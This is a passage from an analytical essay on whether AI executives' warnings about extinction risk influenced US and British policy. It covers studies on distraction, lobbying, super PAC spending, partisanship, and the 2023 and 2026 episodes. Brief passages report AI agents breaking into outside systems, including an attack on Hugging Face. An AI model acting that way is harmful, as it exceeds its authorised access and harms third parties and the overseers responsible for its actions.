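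That is a fair objection to letting a guess settle every question, but it does not justify ignoring the danger. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday". It relies on a more modest principle, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. People who insure a house against fire accept this principle, and they still pay for ordinary repairs such as fixing the roof.

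Loi and colleagues also trace funding and staffing. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has given $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's year-long series of forums on AI. This is solid evidence of access. To prove crowding out, however, they would have to show that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms from AI. Open Philanthropy also funds work on malaria and farm animals, so the money might have gone to those causes instead.

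### Three stories about the future

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, ask how the stories people tell about AI could limit policy. They treat these stories as sociotechnical imaginaries, or shared pictures of the future, and pick one text for each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, represents people who fear extinction. Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study present harms. The comparison has four dimensions:

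| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Growth without limit | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival | Markets, ambition and risk-taking | Care, shared authorship and the right to refuse |
| Science and technology | Progress may escape human control | Can solve any material problem | Political, and not always the answer |
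| Human agency | A brief chance to build an "off switch" | Only free markets lead to prosperity | Injustice continues unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three texts treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. They argue that this narrows the range of policies governments consider, and they see signs of it in several countries. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. They say this threshold rests on the assumption that bigger models are more dangerous, and that it neglects harm to workers.

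The study analyses the texts of three manifestos and briefly describes some national policies, but it uses no interviews, voting records or budgets that could show how decisions were made. It acknowledges that how such ideas reach policymakers is unclear and leaves that question to later research. None of the three manifestos comes from the head of a company that builds frontier AI, so the study provides even less evidence about insiders.

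The standard for calling all three stories deterministic is also rather loose. It would cover almost any warning that something bad will happen unless people act, including a doctor's advice to stop smoking. They also give a contrary example themselves. They describe Britain's AI Security Institute as studying both catastrophic risks and more immediate problems such as bias and misuse, so a government that took up the fear of catastrophe did not have to drop its other concerns.

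### Whether reading about extinction reduces other worries

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 to test the crowding-out claim on the public. They recruited 10,800 participants online, balanced for gender and ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines each group read would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

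If fear of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than those who read nothing. These are the differences:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
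| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted here because the researchers tested many hypotheses. The conventional threshold is 0.05. Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the crowding-out claim's prediction, although only one of those six is statistically clear. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly misses the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

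Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. So the results are fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. The article's title states that such stories "do not distract", which is slightly stronger than its finding of no consistent evidence of distraction.

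These ratings are much weaker evidence of what governments do. People can rate themselves as worried about two risks at once, but a committee has limited time for hearings. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If its members become more worried about every kind of AI risk and give four of the ten hearings to extinction, only six are left for present harms, even though concern about those harms has grown. If the members were alarmed enough to hold fourteen hearings, present harms would keep all ten. A legislature responding to a new fear can likewise take money from an existing programme or increase total spending.

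Ranking forces participants to choose, as officials must. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two experiments, but the article's main text reports only ratings. Their participants also read a few headlines once, whereas officials may hear the same warning for years from people they know and trust.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American news outlets' coverage of discrimination by AI varied with the outlets' politics by more than chance would explain. Left-leaning outlets wrote about cases such as the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when face recognition software wrongly flagged her as a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets were more likely to stress mass harm or loss of control. Legislators' priorities may depend more on which outlets their constituents read than on how many warnings executives give.

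### What officials paid attention to

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* found only one substantive discussion of emotion recognition in Congress after a 2020 hearing, and only one mention of software that predicts gender, in 2019. This neglect of present harms began before executives' warnings became famous in 2023, so those warnings can't have caused it. The paper attributes the neglect to a general American reluctance to regulate technology and the difficulty of passing any law.

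Leach studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the ones where Altman and Amodei testified. The first three were about rules for AI in general, the next two covered journalism and election deepfakes, and industry insiders testified at the last. The senators evidently did not spend all their time on catastrophe after hearing about it. None of the six titles mentions discrimination, policing or working conditions, though titles are only a rough guide to what people discuss in a hearing.

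Leach's stronger evidence is that the 21 people who testified, over 15 hours, overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem sensible and others infeasible or even anti-American. Such accounts would narrow the debate whether they dealt with extinction, jobs or competition with China, so who testifies may matter more than which danger they describe.

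The best measure of official attention comes from the states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) took the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one and compared the risks in them with those in a large catalogue of research. It found that 61% of the reports highlighted discrimination and toxic content. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the research literature but in none of the reports, even though this is the danger that executives are supposed to have made everyone talk about.

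Migineishvili and colleagues found that, across economic sectors, the state committees emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, and that their treatment of risks was often brief and vague. Their reports suggest that present harms got too little attention in these states mainly because of enthusiasm about AI, more than because of warnings about future risks. This may not apply to Congress, and AI companies may have concentrated their warnings on Washington and California. None of these studies measures how governments divided their money between present and future risks.

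## The view that money, events and party matter more than stories

The charges of capture, advertising and distraction all assume that executives' warnings affect policy. A more sceptical view is that the warnings hardly matter, and that policy depends on who spends money, what has just gone wrong and which party is in office. Officials hear far more stories about AI than they could act on, and almost any policy has a persuasive story behind it, so a good story by itself explains very little about why a policy was adopted.

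Federal policy since 2023 gives the sceptics some support. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed, despite the welcome the idea received in 2023. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, the government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," as Jacobson and colleagues record. Nobody had shown in the meantime that the dangers were imaginary, so the election is the simplest explanation for the change in policy. Altman's story shifted from danger to competition over the same period, and a sceptic would say he was following the politics.

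Party control has limits too. In December 2025 Trump signed an order limiting state regulation of AI, which a critic quoted by Raw Story described as "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". But in April 2026, when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, Axios' *AI+ Government* still called overriding the states' AI laws "a distant goal". Republicans needed a bill that some Democrats would support.

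Events are harder to separate from stories than the sceptics suggest. When Idaho's legislature debated a bill on algorithms in criminal courts in 2019, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. Jacobson and colleagues report that the account interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The lawsuit was two years old and about health care, and it mattered in that hearing because the witness explained its relevance. Frontier AI companies may also control what outsiders learn about an event, as OpenAI largely did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

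### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, almost 70% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 total. Both companies have spent at a faster rate since then. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from disclosures reported by Fortune (2026) and by Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

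| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and its parent | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | about 3.7 | about 8.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 4.13 | 7.1 |
| April–June 2026 | nearly 2 | 1.2 | 3.57 | 5.99 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These totals exclude campaign donations and state lobbying.

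The amounts are large enough to buy considerable access. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. They lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, but also on military procurement and AI in health care. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and privacy, among other issues. Much of this is ordinary business for a large supplier, so counting all of it as spending on AI danger would greatly overstate that effort.

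The timing of Anthropic's lobbying weakens the case that money put AI on the agenda. The company spent just $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. That was the year Amodei and Altman testified to the Senate about catastrophic risks. The big increases came after Congress had taken up the subject, and were partly a response to government action. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that made its models unavailable, and the company rushed to negotiate. Money could still have mattered more later, when officials were choosing remedies and drafting text.

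Meta's position is also hard to explain by money alone. It consistently spends more on lobbying than any other technology company, yet Axios notes that members of both parties often criticise it for failing to protect children online. Its spending may still have kept them from passing stricter laws.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI money has also gone into elections through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-industry super PAC is Leading the Future, which supports rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its funders include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the group had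 raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June 2026.

Public First Action, on the other side, supports candidates who favour safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given it $40 million in two donations by September. The industry's other camp has raised more, but given Anthropic's donations, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

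The two sides spent against each other in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. Leading the Future opposed his original bill and accepted the modified version that became law, but Fortune (2026) reported that the group had not forgiven him. It spent $8 million opposing him, while groups that favour AI safety rules, including Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting him.

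Bores lost, even though the side backing him spent more than twice as much as the other. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote in a crowded field. By his own account, he did not owe his victory to either side's policy. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but that is weak evidence that its advertisements caused Bores's defeat, because Lasher might have won anyway.

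November's general election went worse for the industry. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together, so its figures are not for AI alone. The side these groups supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) notes that the same groups also backed candidates who were certain to win, and all of them did, so a high overall success rate would have meant little. The AI groups' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

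Campaign money may matter despite these defeats. Groups spend most where they expect a close race, and a candidate who lost by three points with their help might have lost by six without it. Money can also frighten politicians who are never targeted. If Leading the Future's attack on Bores persuaded ten other state legislators not to write AI bills, the effect would be large, but election results would not show it. To detect it, researchers would have to compare what legislators proposed before and after the attack.

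The campaigns seem to have made AI a more visible issue for voters, as Axios had noticed by June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. So the spending helped put AI on the agenda but didn't give the spenders control over what voters thought of it. The spending also blurs the contrast between money and stories, since much campaign money goes toward telling a story to more people.

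### The story of innovation and the race with China

Insiders tell officials at least one other story about AI, which supports nearly the opposite of caution. In one version, AI will bring growth and new industries unless regulation gets in the way. In another, the United States will lose a decisive contest with China if it slows down. The second version is also a risk narrative, with a danger (Chinese dominance), a cause (American delay) and a remedy (chips, energy and light rules) that the companies are well placed to supply.

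Altman described AI to the Senate in 2025 as a contest with China, a story that suits the aims of Leading the Future's funders. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, lists the White House science office, the Congressional AI Caucus and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence among others who have told it, and finds a "remarkable bipartisan consensus" on the subject. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, so government and industry insiders are not clearly separate here.

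The innovation version leads to different requests, including money for research, training for AI workers and partnerships between universities and companies. It also supports the argument that regulation stifles innovation, the most common justification in the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied.

Sceptics can use this rivalry to argue that officials who always have both a warning and a race story available can choose whichever suits what they already wanted to do. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts that year's lobbying with Altman's earlier support for broad regulation. A new administration that disliked regulation would have preferred the race story however well anyone told it, so the contrast does not show that the race story was more persuasive than the danger story.

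Different stories can also support the same policy. Anthropic lobbies for export controls on advanced chips, which people could support because they fear losing to China or because they fear uncontrolled AI. When a government tightens those controls, a researcher cannot tell from the policy alone which fear led to it.

### What happened when legislators received a story

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University tested whether stories attract officials' attention at all. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), they and a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI policy.

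Some messages contained a story, some contained expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. The researchers also varied whether the message emphasised economic and international competition or social and ethical effects. One story was about competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

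Offices that received a story engaged 34% more than the control group, and those that received expert information engaged 28% more. Stories therefore did about as well as expert information, in a field where people might expect legislators to want technical expertise. These increases are relative, so if 100 out of 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, a 34% increase would mean 134 out of 1,000 engaging with a story.

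Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. These actions show attention, the lowest of the four levels of influence. A legislator's aide can click on a story about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity and never mention it to the legislator. The experiment did not measure whether anyone adopted the story's account of the problem, preferred a different remedy or voted differently.

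The study also provides little direct evidence about AI executives. The sender was a think tank with no AI product to sell, and none of the stories was about human extinction. The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when most legislators had heard much less about AI. Schiff and Schiff report that engagement was significantly higher in states without AI laws of their own. By 2026 the subject was new to far fewer legislators, so one more story might have less effect.

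The results show that stories made a difference, which counts against the claim that they do not matter. But offices engaged equally with the economic and the ethical messages, which fits the sceptics' idea that many stories can have the same effect.

### Whether Congress follows the public

An executive who cannot persuade legislators directly might try to alarm the public and wait for legislators to notice. Schiff's 2024 study tests whether legislators notice what the public says about AI. It covers 2017 to 2019 and compares 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Software sorted the messages and articles by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition.

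Schiff then used time-series models, including vector autoregression, to test whether one group's past messages helped predict another group's later ones, after accounting for the second group's own past messages. If members of Congress regularly wrote more about AI shortly after the public did, and their own earlier messages did not explain the increase, the public would appear to be leading.

Schiff found that the public's attention to AI in general predicted Congress's attention to it, and that this was the strongest relationship between the public, the press and Congress. This is somewhat surprising, since an earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. The public also led Congress on the economic side of AI, but not on its ethics.

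A shortage of messages does not easily explain the difference. Members of Congress wrote about ethics almost as often as about innovation (413 messages against 417). Ethics made up 28% of their messages about AI but only 5% of the public's. Experts, campaigners and companies are all plausible sources of their interest in ethics, but the study does not show which were responsible.

Schiff warns that these methods can only "nod towards causation". If a news event prompted the public to write about AI on Monday and members of Congress to do so on Wednesday, the public would seem to lead even though both were reacting to the same event. The data also end before AI safety became a prominent subject. The ethics category combined safety with matters such as racial bias and human rights, so the study cannot show how Congress would respond to a public frightened by warnings of catastrophe.

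### How AI became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues provide the best evidence on party. They received 129 survey responses from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

At that time the parties agreed on a lot. Among those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about what to do. Many more Democrats (67%) than Republicans (38%) favored formal government regulation, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise. More Democrats (51%) than Republicans (18%) also thought the risks of police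 use of AI outweighed the benefits.

The parties also differed on whom to listen to about AI policy, with Republicans ranking private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. This puts an executive who asks for regulation in an awkward position, because the legislators most willing to listen to companies are the least inclined to regulate.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight over a new subject: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the subject gets attached to. They traced these through four cases in three states.

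| Case | What the debate was about | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Began with racial bias, ended with transparency | Bail insurers pushed for the bill | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019 and 2021, AI in hiring | First notice and consent, then reporting applicants' race | No witnesses at the first bill's House committee | Both parties in 2019; some Republicans opposed in 2021 |
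| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Insurers and business groups against civil rights and consumer groups | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Bias, effectiveness and privacy | Six academics for, two industry witnesses against | Democrats and some Republicans |

In Idaho, a change of story seemed to make a large difference to a bill on software for assessing defendants. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyer called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that nobody could see inside the "black box", and the bill later passed unanimously.

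However, the bill had changed along with the argument. Its sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias and kept only the requirement to give the public access to information about it. Opponents may have accepted the new bill because it demanded less. Money was also involved, since algorithms that help courts release defendants without bail threaten the companies that insure bail. The director of those companies' trade association helped to draft the bill, and he presumably cared how it would affect them, however sincere his concern about black boxes.

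Party alone does not easily explain how Colorado Republicans responded to AI regulation. Some who had vocally opposed regulating AI in insurance supported strict rules on facial recognition a year later, when the subject, the witnesses and the interests at stake were different. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academic witnesses helped, and that the facial recognition industry was poorly organised. Clearview AI, which spoke against the bill, had little lobbying experience.

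All four cases ended in new laws, so they cannot show how often party conflict kills a bill. They do suggest that party loyalties were not fixed when an issue was new, and that advocates could sometimes avoid triggering them by choosing their argument and witnesses carefully. Jacobson and colleagues expected this to become harder as AI developers got better at lobbying, and the spending of 2025 and 2026 suggests that the developers are at least trying to improve.

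### Whether it matters who gives the warning

None of these three studies varied the speaker, so they don't show whether a warning has more effect when it comes from the head of an AI company than from a scientist with nothing to sell. Research on framing usually concentrates on the message. For example, for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a FrameWorks Institute study involving 8,255 Americans, researchers drew up candidate metaphors, values and ways of presenting the issue. A test of insiders' influence would have to keep the words the same and change the name attached to them.

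Adam Zelizer's work is a model for doing this with legislators. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he described working for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefing about 75 legislators on real bills. He briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills out of 16, so he could compare legislators' positions on bills with and without a briefing. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) uses experiments like this to show that information affects the positions legislators take.

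For AI, researchers could brief legislators on real bills and attribute the same warning to an executive, an independent scientist or nobody. Other legislators would get the story about China or a dry description of the bill. To avoid deceiving anyone, researchers could use the 2023 statement on extinction risk as the warning. Both company heads and university scientists signed it, so researchers could truthfully attribute it to either.

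The researchers would need to measure more than clicks. They could ask legislators what they saw as the main problem, which remedy they preferred and whether they supported the bill, and later check how they voted. If the executive's name made the warning more persuasive, insiders would have influence because of their position. If the name made no difference, the warning would matter more than who gave it. The name could also make the warning less persuasive, especially among Democrats, who ranked companies lower as a source of advice. If legislators split by party regardless of what they read, the sceptics would be largely right.

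Such an experiment would need about 385 legislators in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Together, the two groups would include more than a tenth of the country's state legislators, whereas Jacobson and colleagues heard from fewer than one in fifty. Zelizer's design partly solves this problem by using each legislator several times. With 75 legislators and 16 bills, it has 1,200 combinations to compare, though several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

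Even a good experimental result would only show how a legislator responds to one briefing, not to months of meetings with lobbyists in an election year. Researchers cannot randomly assign a $100 million campaign fund or a change of president, so they will still have to judge the effects of money and party from cases where several things changed at once.

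## Whether the warnings put AI danger on the agenda

Governments took up the dangers of AI at the highest level twice, in 2023 and in the autumn of 2026. Both times, AI executives had given loud public warnings shortly before, and officials had other reasons to act.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The main events of the first episode fit into a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
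| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | Date of the open letter asking for a six-month pause; newspapers cover it a week later |
| 29 March | British ministers publish a white paper proposing light regulation |
| 1 May | The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announces he has left Google and warns about AI |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House |
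| 16 May | Altman testifies to the Senate |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives sign the statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
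| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The dates alone rule out some popular claims about the warnings. Altman had been at the White House with three other chief executives twelve days before his testimony, so the testimony cannot have brought AI to the White House's attention. The statement on extinction did not introduce the idea to Downing Street, because Sunak had met three executives on 24 May, six days before it came out, and issued a joint statement with them that listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

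In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the British government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It does not seem to have done much about that risk. In the white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Ten weeks later, in Washington, Sunak announced what he called the first global summit on AI safety.

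That change is the best evidence that warnings mattered in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both available before ministers published the white paper, so the products alone don't explain why the government later shifted its emphasis from innovation to safety. But officials take months to write a white paper, so this one may reflect what they thought in 2022. Sunak also had another motive. In June he told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, an attractive role for a country that had recently left the European Union.

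### Whose warnings they were

Only some of the warnings that spring came from executives. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the pause letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised the May statement, which listed two academics, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, first among its signatories, ahead of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei.

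In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the statement's only sentence in full, including its call to make the risk of extinction "a global priority". This shows that the statement reached him, but not whether he would have quoted it without the executives' names, because he credited it to leading AI experts in general.

A small comparison from the White House has the same problem. On 30 March a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that everyone on Earth would die. She laughed, mostly at the reporter's delivery. Two months later, when reporters asked her about the May statement, she replied soberly that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The second warning had more respectable signatories, but it was also much milder, and the White House had spent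 the weeks in between on the subject.

The word "frontier" is better evidence of insider influence. The leading companies used it for their most capable models, and in July four of them founded a Frontier Model Forum. In September British ministers renamed their Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and they focused the Bletchley summit on frontier AI, which excluded most of the AI people were already using. Policy researchers outside the companies also used the term, so the companies were not solely responsible for its adoption. Still, the British government had adopted a definition of the problem that made the companies' employees some of the main experts on it.

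The American government was less willing to do so. Biden met a group of academics and campaigners in San Francisco in June, including Joy Buolamwini, whose research had found that commercial face analysis software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. His order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities. In a London speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Harris gave the executives' word "existential" a different meaning, arguing that a patient who loses health coverage because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

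### What officials remembered

Executives play a modest part in officials' own accounts of 2023. Reuters reported on the day of the White House meeting that Biden had used and experimented with ChatGPT. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the order, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Reed added that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, and that it had added to his worries.

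Reed was telling a good story to a reporter, and he had an obvious reason to present the president as someone who had worked things out from experience and not from a meeting with Sam Altman. But a demonstration can be very persuasive, and nobody needs technical training to understand a fake picture of their own dog. (Sunak's memories would need discounting for a different reason, since he became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.)

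AI also reached the agenda of governments that had heard less from the executives. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns. On 11 April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, with a strong emphasis on keeping forbidden content out of the answers. Neither needed American executives to tell it that AI was a problem, and neither treated loss of control as the main danger. This suggests that ChatGPT was enough to get governments' attention, and that each government then defined the problem by what it already worried about.

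Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, also date the growing political conflict over AI to ChatGPT's release. They take this as the starting point for their close reading of 31 texts by prominent commentators and do not test it, but it fits the Italian and Chinese cases.

The product probably did most to put AI on the policy agenda in 2023, while the warnings did more to put catastrophic risk on it, especially in Britain. Academics and campaigners wrote or led the best-known warnings. Executives contributed their signatures and their access to government. The access may have mattered more, because Downing Street first used the phrase "existential threats" officially on the day three of them visited.

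Washington's attention to AI danger did not last. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports little follow-up. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order soon after returning to office.

### Washington before Amodei's essay

By 2026 AI danger was already a familiar topic. In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) suggested that the executives' grand proposals might be "pipe dreams" in a city that often mishandles technology policy. But in May, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, leaders across the government were "spooked" by what the newest systems could do, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), though disagreements within the administration held up any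 response. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were getting the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their most powerful models, which Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) said would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

By 2 August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, other current and former employees spoke out, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the OpenAI intrusion.

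The Senate was also already working on AI safety. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that the same negotiations were in trouble over how far the bill should go.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the day after that, on Saturday 12 September. The essay therefore came too late to explain why Congress was discussing AI danger. It could still have made the discussion more urgent or changed what people wanted to do.

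### The response in Congress

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI soon made similar calls to slow down, as Basu (2026) noted in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said he spoke that Saturday night with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, about a "path forward" for the legislation they were working on.

This is unusually good evidence of Amodei's access to Thune and of how quickly Thune acted after the warning. Thune told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that Amodei had telephoned him before publishing and that the two had also discussed his bill. Within hours of publication, Thune, the Senate's most powerful member, called Klobuchar, his partner on the bill. But the two senators had introduced versions of it in earlier years, and their talks had run into difficulty the day before, so they had plenty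 to discuss that weekend without Amodei. Of the warnings themselves, Thune thought "the threats are real" but also that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering".

The call did not save the bill. Three days after the essay, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch, several of them told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that by 16 September the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". At the end of the month Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, confirmed that the talks were at a standstill, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Amodei's essay had given neither side a reason to yield. Democrats wanted to make companies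 test models before release, whereas Thune's bill made testing voluntary.

Senator John Kennedy, who had asked Altman in 2023 whether he would like to run an AI agency, tried a quicker route. He sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring that developers be able to shut down their systems. Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip most of its procedure, but a single senator can stop the bill. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the bill was blocked. Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress would risk killing innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, as Anadolu Agency reported in Turkish. Kennedy was responding to the alarm of that month, but he did not take his remedy from the essay. A shutdown switch was not among Amodei's three steps, and a bipartisan House bill already proposed one.

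The same is true of most other proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, while Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with subpoena power. Basu observed that the proposals did not neatly match what the companies were asking for. Amodei had helped draw attention to the danger, and people who wanted to halt his company's work could use that attention as easily as he could.

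### What politicians said had moved them

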